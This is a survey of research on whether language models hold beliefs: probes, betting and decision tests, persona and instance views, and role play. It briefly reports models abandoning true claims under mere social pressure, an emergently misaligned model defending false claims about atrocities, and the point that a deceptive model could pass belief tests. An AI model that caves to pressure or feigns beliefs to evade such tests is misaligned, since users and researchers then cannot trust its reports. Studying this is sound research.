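This design limits what the study can show about belief. A person who picks 5 from a list of primes doesn't believe that 7 is wrong, so if she picks 7 a minute later, she hasn't changed her mind. When every option is correct, the choice may be closer to a preference or a plan than to a belief about the world. The study is better evidence of whether a model's written reasoning ends in the choice it was already going to make than of whether the model would keep the same belief about a bridge.

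Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, test beliefs that should be much firmer, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. They count a belief as core if an agent continues to protect it even when it can't answer a challenge to it. They challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 with social pressure and general skepticism, giving no evidence against the particular claim. Models reversed or suspended each tested commitment in at least one conversation, though some of the newer models held out longer.

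Sokol and colleagues count this as evidence against core beliefs under the tested conditions. Giving up a claim isn't in itself evidence against belief in general, since most beliefs aren't core beliefs. Someone who believes that a friend lives in Germany will drop the belief on hearing that the friend has moved, whereas the models gave way without receiving any evidence, which does count against belief. Still, the result doesn't show how common such conversations are, and people too sometimes say that they agree just to end an argument. A model that concedes to an insistent user that the Earth is flat may have accepted the claim for the sake of the conversation. If so, it should still rely on a round Earth when the same user asks what time it is in Tokyo.

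## Use in reasoning and action

If a model concedes that the Earth is flat but still relies on a round Earth to work out the time in Tokyo, the calculation is better evidence of what it believes than the concession. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard, which they call "use", requires a model to rely on a candidate belief state in this way when it produces its output. A state could meet the other three standards, accuracy, coherence and uniformity, without affecting anything the model does.

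If a model uses a representation, the accuracy of that representation should affect how well the model performs. For example, if the Mill Road assistant relies on a state that represents whether the bridge is closed, correcting a mistake in that state should generally improve its routes.

### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions for deciding when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

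- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition with their accuracy standard, and her use condition with their own. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant for belief, because any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits this condition, but for a different reason. Harding included it because she held that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone. For example, an assistant that wrongly represents the bridge as closed may still get the traveler to the station on time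 if the detour is just as quick.

Checking whether a model uses a representation is much easier for grammar than for belief. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If researchers edit its representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely. The belief that a bridge is closed has no single word whose probability researchers could check in the same way. Harding also defines use relative to a task, which a general account should avoid, according to *Representation in large language models*. This objection is especially strong for belief. A state that the assistant uses only to answer yes-or-no questions about the bridge would meet Harding's criterion for that task, but a belief should also affect the routes the assistant plans.

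### Altering a candidate state

Herrmann and Levinstein use an imaginary case to show what editing activations can reveal. A model reads that it is raining, that the person leaving the house doesn't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it along the candidate truth direction, toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, it was probably relying on the edited state. A sensible person who lost that belief and kept the rest might also give this answer. An answer of "apple", or a string of nonsense, would be much weaker evidence, because the edit might have damaged the computation. Marks and Tegmark made edits of this kind while a model labeled statements true or false, which tests whether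 the model uses a state in its reports but not whether it uses the state in making plans.

### One belief, different acts

The umbrella case works only because the prompt specifies what the person wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

A single act cannot test a belief, because how an assistant acts also depends on what is at stake. Two honest assistants can give opposite advice when both have a credence of 0.3 that the Mill Road bridge is closed. One planning a trip to the airport may recommend the detour because a missed flight is expensive, while one planning a stroll recommends the bridge.

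### Bets, searches and challenges

One solution is to tell the model what to aim for. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models for their confidence in answers and forecasts, then checked whether the models acted accordingly. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, which their developers have since replaced.

In one experiment, the models placed bets. The warm-up prompt described a fair coin, a market that put the chance of heads at 25%, and a budget of $100. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs $0.25 in this market and is worth $0.50 on average. To maximize average winnings, a bettor should put all $100 on heads. A bettor with logarithmic utility, for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, should bet about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet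 on the wrong side.

The models did much worse when they had to form their own opinions. Pal and colleagues told them to bet in line with their beliefs on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The models bet on the side favored by their own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets for their stated confidence than not betting at all would have been.

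Seeing the market's odds could have changed the models' confidence, but this doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. Suppose a model is 60% confident of an event and the market says 80%. It should bet against the event, because the price is too high. If it raises its confidence to 70% after seeing the market's odds, it should still bet against the event, only less. The model may instead be betting on the event because it expects the event to happen, and ignoring the price. The coin toss doesn't rule out this mistake, since both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

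In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions. In a separate conversation, Pal and colleagues offered them a search tool that would reliably give correct answers and told them to use it only if they were unsure. Because models may reasonably differ in how unsure they must be before they search, the researchers measured only whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose. The scale ran from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model always did. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to 0.

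The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models backed down. A sensible model should back down more readily when it is less confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this most consistently, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17, a rough figure because only seven models were tested. Pal and colleagues report that repeated sampling, which measures how often a model gives the same answer, matched behavior better than stated confidence did, with average consistency of 0.614 against 0.361. But they used sampling only in the experiment where they challenged the models' answers, and stated confidence only in the other two, so the difference may come from the tasks.

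A model can also report useful confidence figures but fail to act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined whether models decline to answer when mistakes are heavily penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models kept answering even when penalties were high, and lost far more points than they would have by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low.

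Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatches and think both are partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the confidence that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence at all. In the betting experiment, one result counts against a complete lack of fixed confidence. The directions of each model's bets under the two kinds of utility were about 90% correlated, so something fairly stable was guiding the bets, even though the stated confidence did not capture it.

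### Tests that leave the goal open

Telling a model to maximize its winnings doesn't guarantee that it will try. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for tests that don't depend on the model's goals. They assume only that the model is roughly rational: it tends to choose actions with better expected results, but may be somewhat random or fall back on habits. Under this assumption, if the probability the model reports is the credence it acts on, its behavior should pass two tests.

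The sufficiency test checks whether the report contains everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its choice. Suppose that the assistant reports a 60% chance of closure on 100 days, and recommends the detour on 50 of them. If the report is complete, the bridge should turn out to be closed about equally often on the detour days and the others. If it was closed on 80% of the detour days and 40% of the others, the choices contained information that the report left out. In symbols, the requirement is

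a ⊥ θ | p

where a is the action, θ is the true state of the bridge and p is the reported probability. The formula means that once we know p, learning a tells us nothing more about θ.

A model that chose at random and reported random numbers would pass this test, because neither would contain any information. The monotonicity test excludes such a model by requiring choices to shift as the reported probability rises. With more than two options, we can't require each option to become steadily more or less common. For example, an assistant might recommend checking the council's website most often when it is least certain. The test instead uses the sum

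S(p) = Σ qₐ(p) · dₐ

where qₐ(p) is how often the model chooses action a when it reports p, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth to it if the bridge is closed than if it is open. In this invented example, d is 0 for the direct route, 0.6 for checking first and 1 for the detour:

| Reported probability of closure | Direct route | Check first | Detour | S(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
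| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

Checking first becomes more common and then less common, but S rises throughout, so the assistant passes. Researchers don't know the values of d, so they search for any set of values that makes S rise. A model fails only if no such set exists.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each.

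All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, most by a small margin. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a patient's true condition if they knew the model's choice as well as its stated probability. On average, knowing the choice reduced the prediction error by 15% for Llama and about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In several combinations it did not help at all. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six were consistent with passing but could have been flat in places, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

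The sufficiency test relies on an assumption about what the model values. Suppose the assistant dislikes sending people along wet roads and recommends the detour whenever it rains. If the bridge also closes more often in the rain, the assistant's recommendations will correlate with closures, and it will seem to know more than it reports. Yamin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Without such a restriction, any behavior would count as rational.

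Passing both tests would not establish that a model believes what it reports. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes, some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs could make the same choices. They describe passing as failing to disprove the report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

A model can act on the probabilities it reports even when those probabilities are incoherent. The probability it reports that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities for patients with and without some other characteristic, weighted by how likely each case is. All the models violated this rule considerably, and those that did well on the decision tests did not reliably follow it more closely.

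### One credence behind sixteen answers

Pal et al. and Yamin et al. compare a model's choices with a number it reports. Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the report as another piece of behavior. They ask whether a single hidden number can account for everything a model says and does about a question. If it can, they interpret the number as the model's degree of belief.

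They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: whether a real patient had chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and smoking.
- Werewolf: whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf, given the transcript of a game so far.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment had produced a higher average response.

The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three answers were probability judgments, given as a number from 0 to 1, a choice among five numerical ranges, and a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. In each domain, one decision prompt left the standard for acting up to the model, and the other 12 specified when it should act.

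Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z. It lies between 0 and 1 and takes one value per case. They assume that when a model states a probability, the number it gives follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe random numbers between 0 and 1:

a | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

Here a is the model's stated probability, and ~ means "is drawn from". The distribution has mean z, so if z = 0.3, the model's stated probabilities will average 0.3. The number φ measures precision. If φ is 20, most of the stated probabilities will fall between about 0.2 and 0.4, and a larger φ would bring them closer to 0.3.

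For the yes-or-no decisions, they use a logistic curve, which turns z into a probability of saying yes:

log(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z / (1 − z))

Pⱼ is the probability that the model answers yes to decision j. The constant αⱼ measures how readily it answers yes to that decision, and βⱼ, which must be positive, measures how sharply its answer depends on z. The model's threshold for the decision is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, which occurs when log(z / (1 − z)) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ. If the threshold for a detour is 0.2 and β is 3, then α is about 4.16, and the assistant will recommend the detour with a probability of about 0.08 when z is 0.1, 0.5 when z is 0.2, and 0.83 when z is 0.3. With a larger β, it would switch more abruptly.

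The equations allow for randomness in each output but treat these random errors as independent, so any systematic connection between a model's answers about a case has to come from z.

The simplicity of the curves matters because, if they could take any shape, good predictions would not be evidence of belief. Each value of z could then encode a complete list of 16 answers, so one number could fit any behavior. Wilder argues in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so the predictions have to work the way they would if the system had beliefs. This requires a standard of rational behavior, such as the one in Savage's theorem. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and then two hidden numbers instead of one, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

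To test the idea, they fitted the curves on one set of cases and made predictions about others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions to predict the judgments. They scored predictions mainly by concordance. If a model recommends screening one patient but not another, the prediction should rate screening as more likely for the first. Concordance is the share of such pairs ranked correctly, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

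For the strongest models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed a general ranking of the models' capabilities. The weakest models' decisions depended only loosely on z, while stronger models came closer to always answering no below some value of z and yes above it.

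For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other outputs combined. This looks very different from the bets Pal and colleagues observed. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, are newer, and their prompts all told the models to reason before answering, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' methods asked for a bare "T" or "F". The measures also differ. Concordance measures how well a prediction ranks cases, so a model can score well even if it always acts too cautiously for the confidence it states.

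### A threshold, a cost and a bet

The 12 decisions with instructions test whether models act at the right point. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision in three ways, for each of four values of a number r. Applied to the Mill Road bridge, the prompts would be:

- Threshold: recommend the detour if the probability that the bridge is closed is at least some stated figure.
- Error costs: sending the traveler to a closed bridge is r times as bad as sending her on an unnecessary detour.
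- Bet: accepting gains r points if the bridge is closed and loses 1 point if it is open.

To see why these can be the same decision, let p be the credence that the bridge is closed. The bet is worth p × r − (1 − p) × 1 on average. This is above zero when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), so 1/(r + 1) is the matching threshold. It is 20% when r is 4, and 33.3% when r is 2. The error costs give the same result. With a credence of 0.30, the assistant should decide as follows:

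| How the prompt puts it | r = 4 (threshold 20%) | r = 2 (threshold 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.30 is above 0.20: detour | 0.30 is below 0.333: bridge |
| Error costs | Bridge 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, detour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7: detour | Bridge 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, detour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7: bridge |
| Bet | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = +0.5: accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1: decline |

An assistant that follows this pattern in all three versions acts as if its credence is between 20% and 33.3%. Suppose instead it recommends the detour under error costs with r = 2 but declines the bet with r = 4. If it is following both instructions exactly, its credence would have to be above 33.3% in the first case and below 20% in the second, so no single credence fits both choices.

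GPT-5.6 Terra followed the thresholds in its instructions most closely, and the prompt's wording had little effect on its decisions. The less capable Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the thresholds less closely and showed framing effects, acting at different levels of z depending on how the prompt worded the decision. In particular, weaker models often required a higher z to accept a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be rational for a risk-averse model.

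Smolin and Wilder conclude that even some of the weaker models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. This is plausible if a model's thresholds are systematically wrong. For example, an assistant that accepts bets only above 50% will wrongly decline the one at r = 4, but we can still predict its choices about other bridges from its credences. The conclusion is harder to accept for models whose choices depend only loosely on z, and Smolin and Wilder themselves say that thinking of early language models as having beliefs is not necessarily productive.

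To see whether their account would work in new situations, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves for the 12 decisions with a single equation:

log(Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)) = α + β · [log(z / (1 − z)) − log(τⱼ / (1 − τⱼ))]

Here τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and α and β are now the same for every wording. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have an α of 0 and a very large β. The equation was fitted to two wordings and tested on the third, then fitted to two domains and tested on the third, and finally tested on a wording and a domain that had both been left out of the fitting. For the strongest models, its predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so a weaker model's bets are a less reliable guide to how it will weigh errors.

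The matched prompts also provide some evidence about whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it. If a model merely accepted that a bridge was closed whenever a mistake would be serious, it would treat the closure as more probable as r rose, and would act at lower levels of z than its instructions required. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly did not do this, which is some evidence of belief rather than acceptance. But the stakes were only points and hypothetical losses, so the models may have had little reason to be cautious.

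### What the hidden number may be

Smolin and Wilder studied questions with two possible answers and decisions that a model makes once. They did not examine long tasks, in which an assistant has to keep using a belief while it gathers evidence and changes its plans. The prompts that specified a threshold used values between 5% and 33.3%, so they did not test decisions that call for high confidence. An assistant that should close a road only if it is 95% sure that the bridge is unsafe might behave less predictably.

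A hidden number can predict behavior well without being a belief. In the kidney cases, z might measure how unhealthy a patient sounds. A model that associated alarming descriptions with high numbers and a tendency to recommend screening would then appear to have a belief about kidney disease. Transfer to the other domains makes this less likely, because sounding unhealthy has nothing to do with finding a werewolf, but each domain could have its own substitute for belief. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions contained information about the true answer that z lacked, and found little for the strongest models. This supports treating z as a summary of the model's information about the answer, though a good enough substitute would also pass this test.

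Because the model is instructed to reason first, it could respond to each prompt by writing down an estimate of the probability and comparing it with the threshold. The written estimate would guide the decision, as a belief should, but the model might have worked it out from scratch each time. ("Which system holds the belief" describes an experiment on how much such reasoning changes a model's estimates.) Agreement across prompts would then show that the model reliably reaches similar conclusions from the same evidence, but not that it had the belief before being asked.

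Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. For an interpretationist, the successful predictions are strong evidence of belief, at least for these decisions. A functionalist would also want to find an internal state that plays the role of z, and could use the matched prompts to specify exactly what to look for. Suppose the assistant's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.30, and an edit to its activations lowers that credence to 0.15. The assistant should then stop recommending the detour at a threshold of 20%, whether the prompt uses a threshold, error costs or a bet. Its decisions at 5%, 10% and 33.3% should stay the same.

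## Which system holds the belief

Suppose a traveler tells the assistant that she has just walked across the Mill Road bridge, and the assistant reports that the bridge is open. She then asks for a flood story, in which the model plays a ferryman who says that the bridge is closed. In another conversation, the same model has only an old closure notice to go on, and the assistant tells a second traveler that the bridge is closed. One set of weights has produced all three reports. Whether they amount to contradictory beliefs depends on what we take the believer to be. There are four main candidates:

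- The weights, which are the same in every conversation.
- An instance, meaning the model together with the text in one context window.
- A character within one conversation, such as the ferryman.
- A character that persists across conversations, so that both travelers are talking to the same assistant.

Each candidate gives a different count of believers:

| Candidate | Assistant says "open" and ferryman says "closed" in one conversation | Assistant says "open" in one conversation and "closed" in another |
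|---|---|---|
| Weights | One believer | One believer |
| Instance | One believer | Two believers |
| Character within one conversation | Two believers | Two believers |
| Character across conversations | Two believers | One believer |

If each character in each conversation is a separate believer, all three reports can be sincere without any believer contradicting itself. Even if there is only one believer, there may be no contradiction, because an instance that believes the bridge is open can say it is closed while playing a part.

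### Models, hardware and threads

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a quasi-agent that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and is tied to the conversation's memory thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize his reasons and defend a different view. Chalmers looks for a single system that actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have.

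The model as an abstract set of weights meets these criteria poorly. It doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn from the traveler that the bridge is open, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. Hardware meets them no better, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. The instance fits better because it is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which hardware runs it.

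Some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example by passing a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same quasi-agent, because each model takes over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind has replaced the old one.

The argument depends on how attention works. At each token, a model stores "keys", which indicate what kind of information is available there, and "values", which contain the information. At later tokens, it retrieves the values whose keys match best, so it draws on its earlier computation as well as the words. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 stored pairs of keys and values (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens).

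Some of what a model stores never appears in the text. When researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line. If a service switched models after the first one wrote "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the first model's stored keys and values, which work only with the weights that produced them. The new model would have to process the text from the start and might choose another rhyme, such as "habit".

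This argument is good for unwritten plans but weaker for beliefs that the conversation makes explicit. After a switch, the new model would read that the traveler had just crossed the bridge and would probably also conclude that it was open. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a new model may recreate some states with similar content. It is therefore reasonable to attribute a belief about the bridge to the thread, but not anything the old model had worked out without writing it down.

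The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a transcript and a shared set of weights connect one step of the computation to the next too weakly for any interlocutor to persist. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he also rejects a reply based on Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, which holds that overlapping links such as memories and intentions are enough for someone to persist, whatever causes the links. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored keys and values carry much more than the transcript does.

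### Characters that persist

Chalmers considers treating each character in a conversation as a separate interlocutor, but does not favor it. Beckmann and Butlin think such views are as promising as the instance view. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognize again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The clearest example is the helpful assistant. Another is an "evil" persona that can appear when researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The model then becomes malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. A possible third is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that people tell him they have found in a chatbot.

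In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona. They edited only the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier messages, moving them slightly toward the assistant persona. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The words of the conversation were the same, so the persona depended partly on stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary.

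If the believer is a persona within one conversation, then the believer changes whenever the persona does. But the new persona keeps everything the old one had learned. If the assistant learned that the bridge was open and then turned into Aura, Aura would already believe it from the start. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, and people usually regard him as the same person before and after the accident.

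If a persona is instead a single believer across conversations, someone who lost her account and prompted the same model to become Aura again would have found the same Aura. But one user could give Aura good evidence that the bridge is open while another gave it good evidence that the bridge is closed, and Aura would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many branches, and that holding different beliefs on different branches is no stranger than a person holding different beliefs at different times. This reply is consistent, but we would still have to specify a conversation before we could say what Aura believes about the bridge. Persistent personas seem better suited to explaining shared values and traits than to explaining beliefs picked up in conversation.

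Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the instance view and the two persona views. They also distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. For instance, models can play Charles Darwin, but there is no Darwin persona. Beckmann and Butlin would probably also consider the ferryman a role, in which case his statement that the bridge is closed need not express anybody's belief.

### Role play and fiction

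Murray Shanahan and others describe a chatbot's behavior as role play, in which a model can produce a wide range of characters. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it makes sense to speak of consciousness in agents that are "mere" simulacra of human behavior. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains chatbots in terms of make-believe. On a fictionalist view, "the assistant believes that the bridge is closed" is like "Sherlock Holmes believes that the butler is lying". Each can be the right thing to say about a story although nobody has the belief. Travelers could still learn about the bridge from the assistant, much as they learn the temperature from a thermometer. Mallory likewise connects the study of chatbots with the study of how scientific instruments give us knowledge.

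Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied role play using a probe that separated factual from nonfactual answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave Gemma 3 27B a script in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings for questions about consciousness flipped back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another script, Gemma made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Readings for questions on that topic reversed, while those for general questions stayed roughly the same. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

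Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite the same experiment as evidence that models represent truth relative to a persona. The experiment's readings fit both interpretations. A reading that flips with every change of speaker is a poor candidate for a belief held by the weights, but it is what we would expect if each side of the argument has its own beliefs.

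The result seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that instructing a model to play a historical character barely changed its probe readings. The two groups used different models, and a long conversation may draw a model further into a part than an instruction does. The placement of the test statements may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took readings at the model's own answers, and a character may affect a model's activations more while the model is speaking. But this can't be the full explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

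### When a character acts

Suppose that the model can manage the traveler's real taxi bookings and, while playing the ferryman, cancels a taxi that would have crossed the bridge. The real cancellation doesn't by itself make the ferryman's belief real. An actor in a fight scene can break a real window without believing that he is in a fight. We call his character's beliefs fictional because the actor has his own beliefs, which would make him stop if the theater caught fire.

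The ferryman case therefore depends on whether some other set of beliefs limits what the model does. If the model says that the bridge is closed but still sends the taxi across it, the closure was true only within the story. If it cancels the taxi, defends the closure when the traveler asks outside the story, and never acts as if the bridge were open, there is no second set of beliefs to contrast with the fictional ones. A skeptic could still deny that the model believes anything, but would need a reason other than that it is playing a part.

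In a similar test, Sturgeon and colleagues had models assert false claims that were common in a character's day, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After further training on in-character exchanges, Llama 3.3 70B defended the false claims 14.2% of the time and true claims from the same era 64.9% of the time. It often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak in character, as an actor might. When a follow-up question depended on one of the false claims, it reasoned from that claim 34.5% of the time.

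More thorough training, based on a written description of each character's voice and worldview, raised these figures to 62.3% and 70.1%. An emergently misaligned version of the model defended false claims, many of them about historical atrocities, 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. So a character's claims can come to guide a model's reasoning much as beliefs would. Whether those claims are merely fictional must be judged separately for each character and training method, and may be a matter of degree.

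### Branches of reasoning

Two instances can differ even if they start with the same text and play the same character, because a model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters, using 30 cases each from the kidney disease, Werewolf and social science domains of their main experiment. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write several separate passages of reasoning about every case, without telling them to settle on a number. After each passage, they asked the model repeatedly for a probability, restarting from the end of that passage each time. This gave them 25 reports per case from each model.

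They then calculated how much of the variation among reports on the same case came from the passage:

share = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages)

For example, suppose that after one passage the assistant reports probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 that the bridge is closed, and after another it reports 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the variance between passages is 0.01. Each report is 0.1 away from the average for its passage, so the variance within passages is also 0.01, and the share is one half. Smolin and Wilder also typically found a share of about one half.

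Instances with the same weights and the same evidence can develop systematically different views. The share of variation doesn't show how far apart the views were, because the total variation may have been small. When Smolin and Wilder used answers given after one passage to predict answers given after another, they still did better than chance, which suggests that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions within a single passage were generally better, sometimes by a lot.

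A researcher who wants to know what the weights contribute should sample many passages and report how much the answers vary. Asking 25 times after a single passage would mostly measure one instance. To test that instance, the researcher should keep the passage fixed and vary the questions, because a different answer after a new passage doesn't show that the instance contradicted itself.

### Answers across characters

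In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two surveys, first without instructions and then after a one-sentence identity such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes". One survey asked about very general beliefs, such as whether the world is good or safe, and the identities barely changed these answers. The other covered 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and morality. The identities changed more of these answers. The tax accountant had the largest effect, and the philosopher and "AI agent" had the smallest.

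Answers that stay the same under every identity are the best candidates for beliefs of the weights. But assigning an identity in one sentence is a weak test, since being a philosopher gives a character no particular reason to think the world is more or less safe. A 171-word prompt describing a contemplative outlook changed more than half of the 119 positions. The surveys also record only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the tax evader's answers expressed beliefs or only fit the role.

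### Naming the believer

Inconsistency counts against a belief only if the conflicting answers come from the same believer. For example, the models Filbry and colleagues tested often broke the rules of probability when they answered related questions in separate chats. This is evidence against coherent credences in the weights, or in an assistant that persists across chats, but not against credences in the separate instances, because each instance answered only one of the questions.

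A researcher could excuse any inconsistency by attributing the belief to a smaller system after seeing the results, just as someone could by dividing an agent's beliefs into ever more fragments. To prevent this, researchers should specify in advance which system they are testing. Suppose a travel company wants to know whether its assistant believes, across all conversations, that a bridge is open. If two customers supply the same evidence and get opposite answers, that counts against the assistant having this belief. If the company claims only that each conversation has its own believer, it has to look for contradictions within a conversation, and it can't use one customer's answer to tell another what the assistant believes.

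## What a test must rule out before it detects belief

Suppose a researcher specifies one instance of the Mill Road assistant as the believer, and a probe then gives "The Mill Road bridge is closed" a reading of 0.9. We would expect this reading if the instance believes the bridge is closed, but the reading is evidence of that belief only if we would not expect it otherwise. Friedman and Duede borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term "severe test" for a test that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

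For example, suppose a probe is equally likely to detect belief or to detect only whether two names often appear together. Either kind of probe has a 95% chance of scoring well on plain statements, so a good score leaves the odds where they were. On negated statements, a belief probe has a 90% chance of scoring well and a probe for paired names has a 5% chance. A good score then raises the probability that the probe detects belief to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. But it counts against only one rival explanation, and there are at least five:

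| Rival explanation | What the reading of 0.9 would mean | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| A property that coincides with truth | "Bridge" and "closed" often appear together | Use statements where truth and the property differ |
| The answer about to be output | The assistant is going to reply "closed" | Ask for a different reply and keep the evidence the same |
| A record of someone else's belief | The traveler thinks the bridge is closed | Give the traveler and the assistant different evidence |
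| Acceptance or pretense | The assistant is being cautious or telling a story | Change the stakes, or end the story |
| Work done by the probe | The probe worked out the closure from the words of a notice | Use activations from before the model has combined the words |

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. With Othello-GPT, probes give very different results when researchers label squares as black or white than when they label them as the current player's or the opponent's. The same could happen with truth if a model's own categories were closer to "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts".

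### The answer about to be output

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted the answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, before the models wrote them. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At each point in a model's written reasoning, the researchers tried to predict its final choice in three ways:

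- A probe read the activations so far and predicted a letter from A to D.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- Another language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer.

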